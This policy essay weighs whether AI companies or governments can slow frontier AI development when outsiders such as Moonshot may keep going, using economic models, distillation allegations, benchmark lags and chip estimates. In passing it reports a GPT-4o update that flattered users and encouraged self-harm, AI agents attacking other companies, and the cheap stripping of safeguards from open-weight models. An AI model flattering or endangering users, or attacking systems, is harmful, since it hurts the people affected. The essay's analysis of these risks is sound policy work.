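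Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree more with the supporters of pacing. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and write that slowing change "can buy valuable time". But they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and think resilience is the most neglected defence. They doubt that fully automated research has arrived, because expert reviewers in their own tests firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

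The remaining disagreement with Amodei is about how much time restraint gains and what is lost in exchange. Time matters a great deal for the projects Fist and colleagues propose. In August they estimated that Chinese organisations would have widespread use of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos in about four months, but the patching programme they propose would take three years. Working faster is also risky. In November Business Standard carried a report linking technology outages in the United States to a rush to fix flaws that AI had found. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks, so there is more and more to defend.

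Slower development could close some of that gap. The plan in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) would spread the final stages over many years, partly to give governments time to make policy. The extra time would help only if governments used it, and if Congress is too slow to limit AI, it may also be too slow to prepare for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, none of which Washington manages well.

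Resilience is also better suited to handling misuse by people than an AI system that escapes control. A hospital can patch its software against known kinds of attack, but a system much more capable than its defenders might keep finding new ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them, and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If the paper is right, defences would have to work sooner and against a stronger opponent than Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

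A rule can be useful even if some developers escape it. An American law could not have bound Moonshot, but it could have required outside testing at OpenAI before the July attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan reason similarly when they recommend better screening of DNA orders, even though some suppliers will not screen. An incomplete rule is worth having if it prevents enough harm by the developers it binds to justify the burdens it imposes.

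### Which premises can be tested

Several of the premises are factual, and evidence could change a reasonable person's mind about them.

| Premise | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers keep going when American ones slow down | See whether Chinese progress changes after American delays, such as Anthropic's postponed training run |
| Others match frontier capabilities within months | Compare the dates on which closed American models and widely available ones first reach the same level |
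| A lead brings lasting advantages | Check whether customers and profits stay with the first company to reach a capability; military advantages are much harder to observe |
| Defences can keep up with attackers | Measure how quickly hospitals and utilities fix known flaws, and repeat the 2024 test of DNA suppliers' screening |

The premise that losing the lead would be worse than the added danger is partly a forecast and partly a value judgement. Research could narrow the range of plausible risks, but people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

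## How much can one unbound developer undo?

A rule that binds only some developers prevents some harms better than others. Suppose swindlers use models from ten developers to write fraudulent messages. If eight of the developers block this, fraud falls even if the other two do nothing. But one capable model that helps anyone who asks may be enough for someone to engineer a harmful virus, however careful the other nine developers are.

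### Types of public good

A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. The smallest contribution sets the amount under a weakest-link rule, and the largest sets it under a best-shot rule.

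In his book *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett uses these three types under slightly different names. He adds mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from something, and coordination, where they only have to do the same thing. Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book that the world can slow climate change without Monaco's help but cannot eradicate polio unless every country takes part. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied Barrett's types to superintelligence, treating technical safety research as a single best effort and avoiding a race between governments as mutual restraint.

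| Type | What decides the result | An example from AI | Effect of one holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort (Hirshleifer's sum) | Everyone's efforts added together | Reducing AI-written fraud | Loses the holdout's share, plus any leakage |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Keeping models from helping to make biological weapons | Can undo everything, if the holdout's model is capable enough |
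| Single best effort (best shot) | The largest effort | Discovering a reliable test for deception in models | None, if somebody else succeeds and publishes |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining | Not letting AI build its successors without human control | Depends on how soon the holdout can do it |
| Coordination | Everyone doing the same thing | A common format for incident reports | Little, once enough developers use it |

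One piece of safety work can belong to two types. A single laboratory can develop a test for deception for everyone, but the test protects people only if every capable developer uses it.

Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution decides the result, so nobody can rely on others to make up for contributing less. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. This is encouraging only if everyone wants the good. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to match the others' precautions, and once the others know this, they have less reason to keep theirs.

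Even when one developer could cause a catastrophe alone, care by the others can still be worthwhile if that developer holds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If four of them cut their own risk to 0.5 per cent and the fifth changes nothing, the total falls to 3.9 per cent. But if the fifth developer's risk is 50 per cent, the same cuts by the other four only lower the total from 54 to 51 per cent. The value of the others' care therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the holdout. Amodei makes the related argument in his November essay that when many developers can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how each of them goes about it.

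### Leakage

Leakage is easiest to measure when total harm is the sum of separate harms. If safeguards at the restrained companies stop 80 million fraudulent messages a month, and scammers then send 20 million of them with an outsider's model, leakage is 25 per cent and the monthly total still falls by 60 million messages. The restrained companies may lose researchers and investors to the outsider as well as customers, and if they buy fewer chips, the outsider may be able to buy them more cheaply.

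Leakage can exceed 100 per cent if the outsider is much less careful with the business it gains. It can be negative if the outsider learns from the leading companies and so slows down when they do.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

When one country's restraint benefits everyone, each country would prefer that the others restrain themselves. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many countries will join a treaty that no court can enforce. He assumes for the sake of argument that every signatory complies, so each country's only decision is whether to sign.

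One of his examples has five identical countries. Each country that cooperates adds 3 to every country's payoff, including its own, but subtracts 4 from its own. No country will cooperate alone, since it would lose 1. If all five cooperate, each ends up with 11. If one then leaves, the other four keep cooperating, because they still get 8 each and would get nothing if they all stopped. The country that left gets 12, since it still benefits from the others' cooperation and has nothing subtracted.

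The others face the same temptation, and in the end only two members remain. They get 2 each, and neither leaves, because the other would then give up and both would get nothing. The three outsiders get 6 each. Together the five countries gain 22, when they could have gained 55.

In Barrett's model, the number of countries that join a treaty is the smallest whole number above the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit that one cooperator brings to each country. Here that is 4 divided by 3, so two countries join. When each country's cooperation is worth more relative to its cost, a treaty needs fewer members to be worth keeping, and more countries can safely stay out. In another example with 150 countries, a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, all of them would join, but each would give up 149 to get back 150.

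Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes the predicted agreements as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". The Paris Call, with sixteen signers and no common limits, looks shallow. Amodei's democratic coordination would be deep and narrow. A few examples don't confirm the theory, since companies may have avoided binding limits for other reasons, including antitrust law.

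The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that cooperation can bring large gains when only a few countries are involved, and cites a successful fur seal treaty among four countries. But AI developers are less alike than the countries in that example, and new developers can enter the field.

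Barrett also warns against applying the result to companies without adjustment, because companies can sometimes sign contracts that courts will enforce. Antitrust law makes such contracts risky for American AI companies that want to slow down together.

Embedded evaluators address compliance, which Barrett thinks is the easier problem. The worst a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left, so a threat that stops members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, if the others notice the cheating. But a threat that stops cheating won't necessarily stop members from leaving. Evaluators can catch a member that breaks its promises, but they don't give Meta a reason to make promises.

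### How a close rival affects the leaders' caution

The outsiders in Barrett's model only benefit from other countries' restraint, but an AI outsider can also make the leading companies less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

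Armstrong and colleagues also consider how much the teams mind losing, which they call enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's skill, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a new rival halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent, even though the rival never wins. The lead usually shrinks as more teams join. When skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

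In this model, a pact could help by reducing enmity among its members or by making them act as one team. How much pressure remained would then depend on their lead over the best outsider. Most of it would persist if that outsider were just behind them, but very little would if it were far behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close cuts precautions. This seems to count against embedded evaluators. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm that can hide a new AI system until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain. The teams in Armstrong's 2013 model choose their safety level only once and cannot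 respond to each other. AI companies revise their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to how evaluators would affect the race.

### A model of the delay

Some dangers depend on the most capable model in existence, whoever built it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Racing to Ruin* that risk depends only on the leading firm's technology, regardless of how close its rival is. For such dangers, a slowdown gains time until the first developer reaches the dangerous level.

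A small model with invented numbers shows how much time. Measure progress in months at the old pace. The leading companies are D = 12 months from a dangerous level and g = 6 months ahead of the best outsider, which therefore has 18 months of progress to make. The leaders slow to a speed of v = 0.5, so they would now arrive after 24 months instead of 12. The outsider moves at speed r and arrives after 18/r months. The delay is the time until the first arrival, minus the 12 months it would have taken anyway:

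delay = min(D/v, (D + g)/r) − D

If the outsider keeps up the old pace (r = 1), it arrives in month 18, and the slowdown has gained six months, which equals the leaders' lead. At two-thirds of the old pace, the leaders would also arrive in month 18. Slowing down further would gain no more time, because the outsider would arrive first. The leaders can never gain more than their lead over a fully independent outsider, so the extra year or two that Amodei wants would require a lead of at least a year.

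But an outsider may rely on the leaders, for example by copying their methods or distilling their models. Let *a* be the share of its progress that it makes independently, and suppose the rest slows with the leaders. Its speed is then r = a + (1 − a)v.

| Independent share of progress (a) | Outsider's speed (r) | Outsider arrives in month | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 6 months |
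| 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 22.5 | 10.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 36 | 12 months |

Once *a* falls to 0.5, the outsider arrives no earlier than the leaders and so no longer limits the delay. In general, this happens when *a* is at or below vg/(D(1 − v)). A longer lead raises this threshold, and a sharper slowdown lowers it. If the leaders slowed to a quarter of the old pace, the outsider would stop limiting the delay only if it made no more than about 17 per cent of its progress independently.

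At *a* = 0.5 the slowdown gains a full year but uses up the leaders' whole lead, so they and the outsider reach the dangerous level together. A supporter of the race argument will call this a defeat, even though somebody who cares only about the time gained will call it a complete success.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Copying has a backlog.** An outsider six months behind can go on learning from what the leaders have already published. Suppose that an outsider with *a* = 0.5 kept the old pace until it drew level in month 12, and only then slowed to 0.75. It would arrive in month 20, and the delay would be eight months instead of twelve.
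- **Progress may speed up.** If AI increasingly does AI research, an outsider could cover six months of old progress in much less time.
- **The leaders can change their minds.** Suppose that they return to the old pace as soon as an independent outsider catches up, in month 12. Everyone then arrives in month 18, so the delay is still six months, but the leaders are level with the outsider instead of behind it. An exit clause need not make a pact useless.
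- **Danger has no sharp edge.** In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. On that view, a delay is worth having only if safety research uses it, and an outsider's early arrival is more or less dangerous depending on how careful it is.
- **Nobody knows the lead exactly.** Companies keep their best models to themselves, so a comparison of released models can mislead.

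*America First* suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. In the model, this would hold back a dependent outsider while preserving the lead, but it would do little about dangers that begin inside the leading laboratories. The essay calls its argument speculation and calls for measuring how much each foreign release depends on public American models, which would come close to measuring 1 − *a*.

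### What this means for a pact and a law

The most advanced developer left unbound by a company pact differs from the one left unbound by a national law. Suppose a domestic company two months behind the leaders declines to join their pact and keeps up the old pace without relying on them. The pact then gains two months. A national law would bind that company too, so the most advanced unbound developer would be the foreign company six months behind, and the law would gain six months.

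But the law has to take effect in time. If it takes effect after 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, leaders who start 12 months from danger will already have reached it. A pact that gained two months would delay the danger only to month 14, so the companies would need either a wider pact or an emergency law.

According to a summary of *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a leading company acting alone would have a lead of 2 to 9 months to spend on safety. Help from the US government would extend this to 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation could allow 10 years. These figures are planning assumptions rather than measurements, but they fit the model, in which an arrangement that binds more developers is likely to have its nearest outsider further behind.

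For fraud and other harms where each company adds to the total, a pact among the companies with most of the customers would achieve most of what a law could, and probably sooner. Harms that a single careless company can cause alone call for a law, because careful companies are more likely to join a pact, while a law can raise the standards of the least careful company in the country. Neither is enough if that company is abroad and can already build a dangerous model.

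### Whether a company should slow down beside a known holdout

A company that fears a catastrophe may still think it should race, because the holdout will race whatever the company does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage while everybody shares the catastrophe, and finds that players race however large the catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race too. The holdout's speed therefore depends partly on what the company does. This objection is weaker if the holdout has already decided to race.

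Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that how much one unbound developer can undo depends on the risk of a disaster, which in their model would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, firms race. When it is high, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm could gain by changing its plan alone. In between, the two firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.

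In one of the model's examples from this middle range, the leader can slow down until a rival that always races catches up. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so slowing down lowers its payoff by about 1.5 per cent. At higher risk, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the lead it gives up. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a company that also cared about the other victims would slow down at a lower level of risk.

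*Racing to Ruin* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for firms that can only stop permanently. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms keep going until disaster strikes, which happens with probability one. If the rival really never stops, a firm that stops can't prevent the disaster and loses the profits it would have made before then. When a rival is known to be holding out, a permanent halt is therefore much harder to justify than a slowdown the company can reverse. Both models have only two firms, so they don't cover a pact of several leaders facing one outsider.

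A company also has reasons to be careful whatever a holdout does, such as keeping its own agents from attacking other companies, as OpenAI's did in July. A known holdout weakens the case for restraint most when the danger depends only on how advanced the leading models are, and the holdout is close behind the leading developers and can advance without them.

The leaders might also bargain with the holdout. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so neither side has to rely on trust alone. But when being first is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between them is moderate, because a distant laggard has little to threaten the leader with and a close one may prefer to try to win.

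## Do outsiders depend on the leading American models?

A pact among American companies would not bind Moonshot, and the more of its progress Moonshot makes independently, the less the pact would slow it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Moonshot's progress is independent, but company investigations, benchmark scores and satellite images give some idea.

### What followers take from the leaders

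Outsiders can draw on American companies in several ways, and a slowdown would not affect them all alike.

| What the outsider uses | How it helps | Effect of an American slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of American models | Examples to imitate, and grades for the outsider's own model | Less to learn from, if better models come out later |
| American models as research assistants | Faster coding and experiments | Less help, for the same reason |
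| Published methods | Less trial and error | Fewer new ideas, but a backlog remains |
| American chips | Computing power for training | None, or cheaper chips if the leaders buy fewer |

Delaying the release of leading American models would limit outsiders' access to their outputs and their help with research, but ideas are harder to hold back. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Knowing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek almost as much as a description of it would have.

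### The distillation allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly gained access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

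MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek may still have gained a good deal. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses and details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the most direct evidence that a follower's progress depends on American releases, because MiniMax could not copy the new model until Anthropic released it.

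Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

The White House made its own accusation in July. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who called the accusation reckless and pointed out that a model's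 output is not under copyright. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports China's position that its AI industry made its progress independently.

Xian's timeline is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) puts the period at 37 days. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 under export controls probably explains the difference from Xian's figure. Even 37 days is very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch. But a developer can add another model's outputs in the last weeks of training, and the February accusation concerned earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

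DeepSeek has answered an older accusation from OpenAI in more detail. It told referees at *Nature*, which published its R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged training the underlying model on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text.

There is now little doubt that Chinese organisations train AI on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing so. It is less clear how much the practice helps.

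DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares two ways of improving a mid-sized model from Alibaba. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 72.6 per cent when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples that the researchers had prepared with the stronger R1, a method called distillation. Distillation was also cheaper. But the researchers added that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

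Distillation cannot be the source of most of the knowledge in Moonshot's models. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Moonshot collected about 7 billion tokens. It trained Kimi K2, its flagship of 2025, on 15.5 trillion, more than two thousand times as many. The outputs would have been most useful for particular skills, and Anthropic says the companies wanted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the matter. It has published evidence of copying, but no measurement of how much the copying improved the companies' models.

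### How close Kimi K3 came

In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, though still behind the leading American ones. American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then concluded that China had caught up.

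Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On that test it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model that was already seven months old.

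Kimi K3 was also well behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. This gap matters more than web design for a pact meant to prevent attacks by AI agents. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

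Estimates of the overall lag depend heavily on the method. In the table, scaling01 uses two indexes that combine many benchmarks. One, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3. The other, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. The last estimate is from *On Kimi K3* by thezvi, who also considers the model "somewhat distilled".

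| Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | About 1.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, compared by trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI index, compared by trend lines | 6.1 months |
| thezvi's judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

These figures all measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. scaling01 also estimates when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Extending the trend gives March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months. This estimate is more relevant to a pact because it concerns the most capable models, but it assumes that past trends continue.

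Release dates distort all such comparisons. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so the true lead was longer than the public one. Chinese companies also test their models less thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 thinks could make the lead look another month shorter than it is.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. On an index of progress across releases, it reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 had been three points behind Fable 5. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime.

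A short lag doesn't prove dependence, because an independent rival could be just as close. The pace of progress is slightly better evidence. Since about autumn 2025, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than the American ones, despite having less computing power. scaling01 suggests distillation as one explanation, but catching up may also be easier than leading, and companies may train for the skills that popular benchmarks test.

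### Chinese methods and Chinese chips

Chinese researchers have contributed methods of their own. In 2024 DeepSeek described a kind of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. A model answers the same question several times, and training rewards the answers that score above the group's average, so no second model is needed to predict how well the first will do. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that Moonshot used a design called hybrid linear attention for K3, which the company says cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text by up to 75 per cent. American laboratories have adopted several Chinese techniques, so each side depends on the other.

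A company that develops its own methods still needs chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) points out that researchers find better methods by running many experiments, which also take computing power.

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, for Epoch AI. They identified cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers could draw. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the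 other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei cannot quickly close the gap with Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow.

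The MIRI team uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a rough calculation puts a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power nearly two and a half years behind, if nothing else differs. The best Chinese models are only months behind. Distillation and original methods probably explain some of the difference, but Chinese companies have also used American chips outside China.

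*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips rented abroad were decisive for developing Moonshot's K3. In November 2026 the US government moved to cut off this supply. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now miss the end of the year. These forecasts come from insiders, and nobody can check them yet. If they are right, Moonshot depends heavily on Nvidia's chips, which a pact to slow down would not cut off, but that would not show that it depends on Anthropic's models.

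DeepSeek has gone furthest in public towards replacing Nvidia. In December it said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). But running a finished model is easier than training one. In May, Anthropic cited government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips.

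Some developers have begun training models on Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Chinese developers prefer Western chips because the software for domestic ones is unreliable, but finds that they could train on domestic chips at extra cost. Chinese developers therefore depend heavily on Western chips now, but that dependence is likely to weaken.

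### Open-weight developers outside China

Mistral and Amazon also publish open weights, and neither has to get round American chip controls. Mistral said it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Amazon designs its own chips and runs some of the world's largest data centres.

Amazon has good access to chips but has not caught up with the leaders. EconoTimes reports that its Ergo model matched Fable 5 after 177 days. Moonshot's figure is 93 days, but the two figures may refer to different American models, so they don't show that Moonshot catches up faster.

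Amazon and Mistral could keep developing models during an American slowdown with the chips and published methods they already have. Losing access to the leading models' outputs would probably hurt them less than it would hurt Moonshot. American AI companies generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Amazon and Mistral have more to fear from a lawsuit than a company in Beijing does. A pact that restrained Moonshot because it depends on the leading models might therefore do little to restrain Amazon, although an American law could bind Amazon directly.

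### Could the United States pace alone?

*America First*, which appeared shortly after the employees' letter of July 2026, gives the fullest argument that coordination among American companies would be enough to restrain Chinese ones. It argues that if Chinese companies mainly distil American models, they rely on those models to keep up and could not take the lead once the models stopped improving.

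The essay acknowledges that it has little evidence for a link between Chinese and American progress: "mostly, I have a few interesting tweets". One of them is the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what went into K3, and the essay says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in it. The essay also accepts that Chinese teams are extremely talented, and it does not favour an immediate global slowdown.

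A follower can change its methods, as Moonshot has already done on a small scale. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. So a single American company that keeps releasing better models can keep all the followers supplied. If Meta stayed out of a pact to slow down, both its own progress and what others learned from its models would weaken the pact.

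If every leading American company held back, a follower would have to do more original research, which the R1 experiment suggests takes far more computing power than copying. Moonshot might manage that research with plenty of chips but would struggle without them. The argument for pacing alone is therefore much stronger if chip controls work.

After a year or two of slowdown, followers would have used up the backlog of public models and papers, but they would also have had time to build their own research programmes. A long slowdown may therefore achieve less than their dependence today suggests.

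### How to measure dependence

A laboratory could measure this dependence most directly by training two copies of an open-weight model with the same budget, one with outputs from American models and one without. Comparing the two copies on each skill would show how much distillation adds. It would not measure the value of ideas, or of using American models as research assistants.

To measure those as well, researchers would have to watch what happens when the leaders slow down. If American progress fell by half and Moonshot's fell by a fifth, the delay model would imply that Moonshot makes 60 per cent of its progress independently. That is slightly above the threshold in the earlier example, where an outsider limits the delay only if it makes more than 50 per cent of its progress independently.

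Researchers could not detect such a change from one release. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, by scaling01's estimate. If its progress slowed by a fifth, it would gain 2.8 points less in a year, but the 90 per cent range for K3's score alone is more than 4 points wide. Researchers would need several models from several companies, and the leaders would have to disclose when they finished their models as well as when they released them.

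Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run looks like a chance to test whether outsiders depend on American models, but the new chip rule arrived in the same month. If Chinese companies slow down in 2027, either could be the cause. Comparing them with Mistral would help separate the two, because Mistral learns from the same American releases and can still buy the chips. If Chinese companies slowed down and Mistral didn't, the chip rule would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could also compare skills. If Moonshot fell behind in coding and tool use, which it allegedly copied from Claude, but not in mathematics, the loss of American outputs would be the more plausible cause.

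## Can a pact or a law reach released weights?

An American slowdown might delay Moonshot's next model, but it can do nothing about Kimi K3, which people worldwide have already downloaded. The same is true of the open-weight models American companies have published. Once a model is released, a rule has to bind the people who hold copies, and most of them have signed no pact and live under many different governments.

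### Why a release is hard to undo

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

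The developer also can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so after an attack it may be unable to tell whether its model was involved.

Safeguards are also weaker once weights are released. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the filters and undo the training. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A company can also weaken safeguards by accident when it adapts a model for a harmless purpose.

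Very large models are harder to misuse because running or altering them takes expensive hardware and some expertise. But one skilled group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out.
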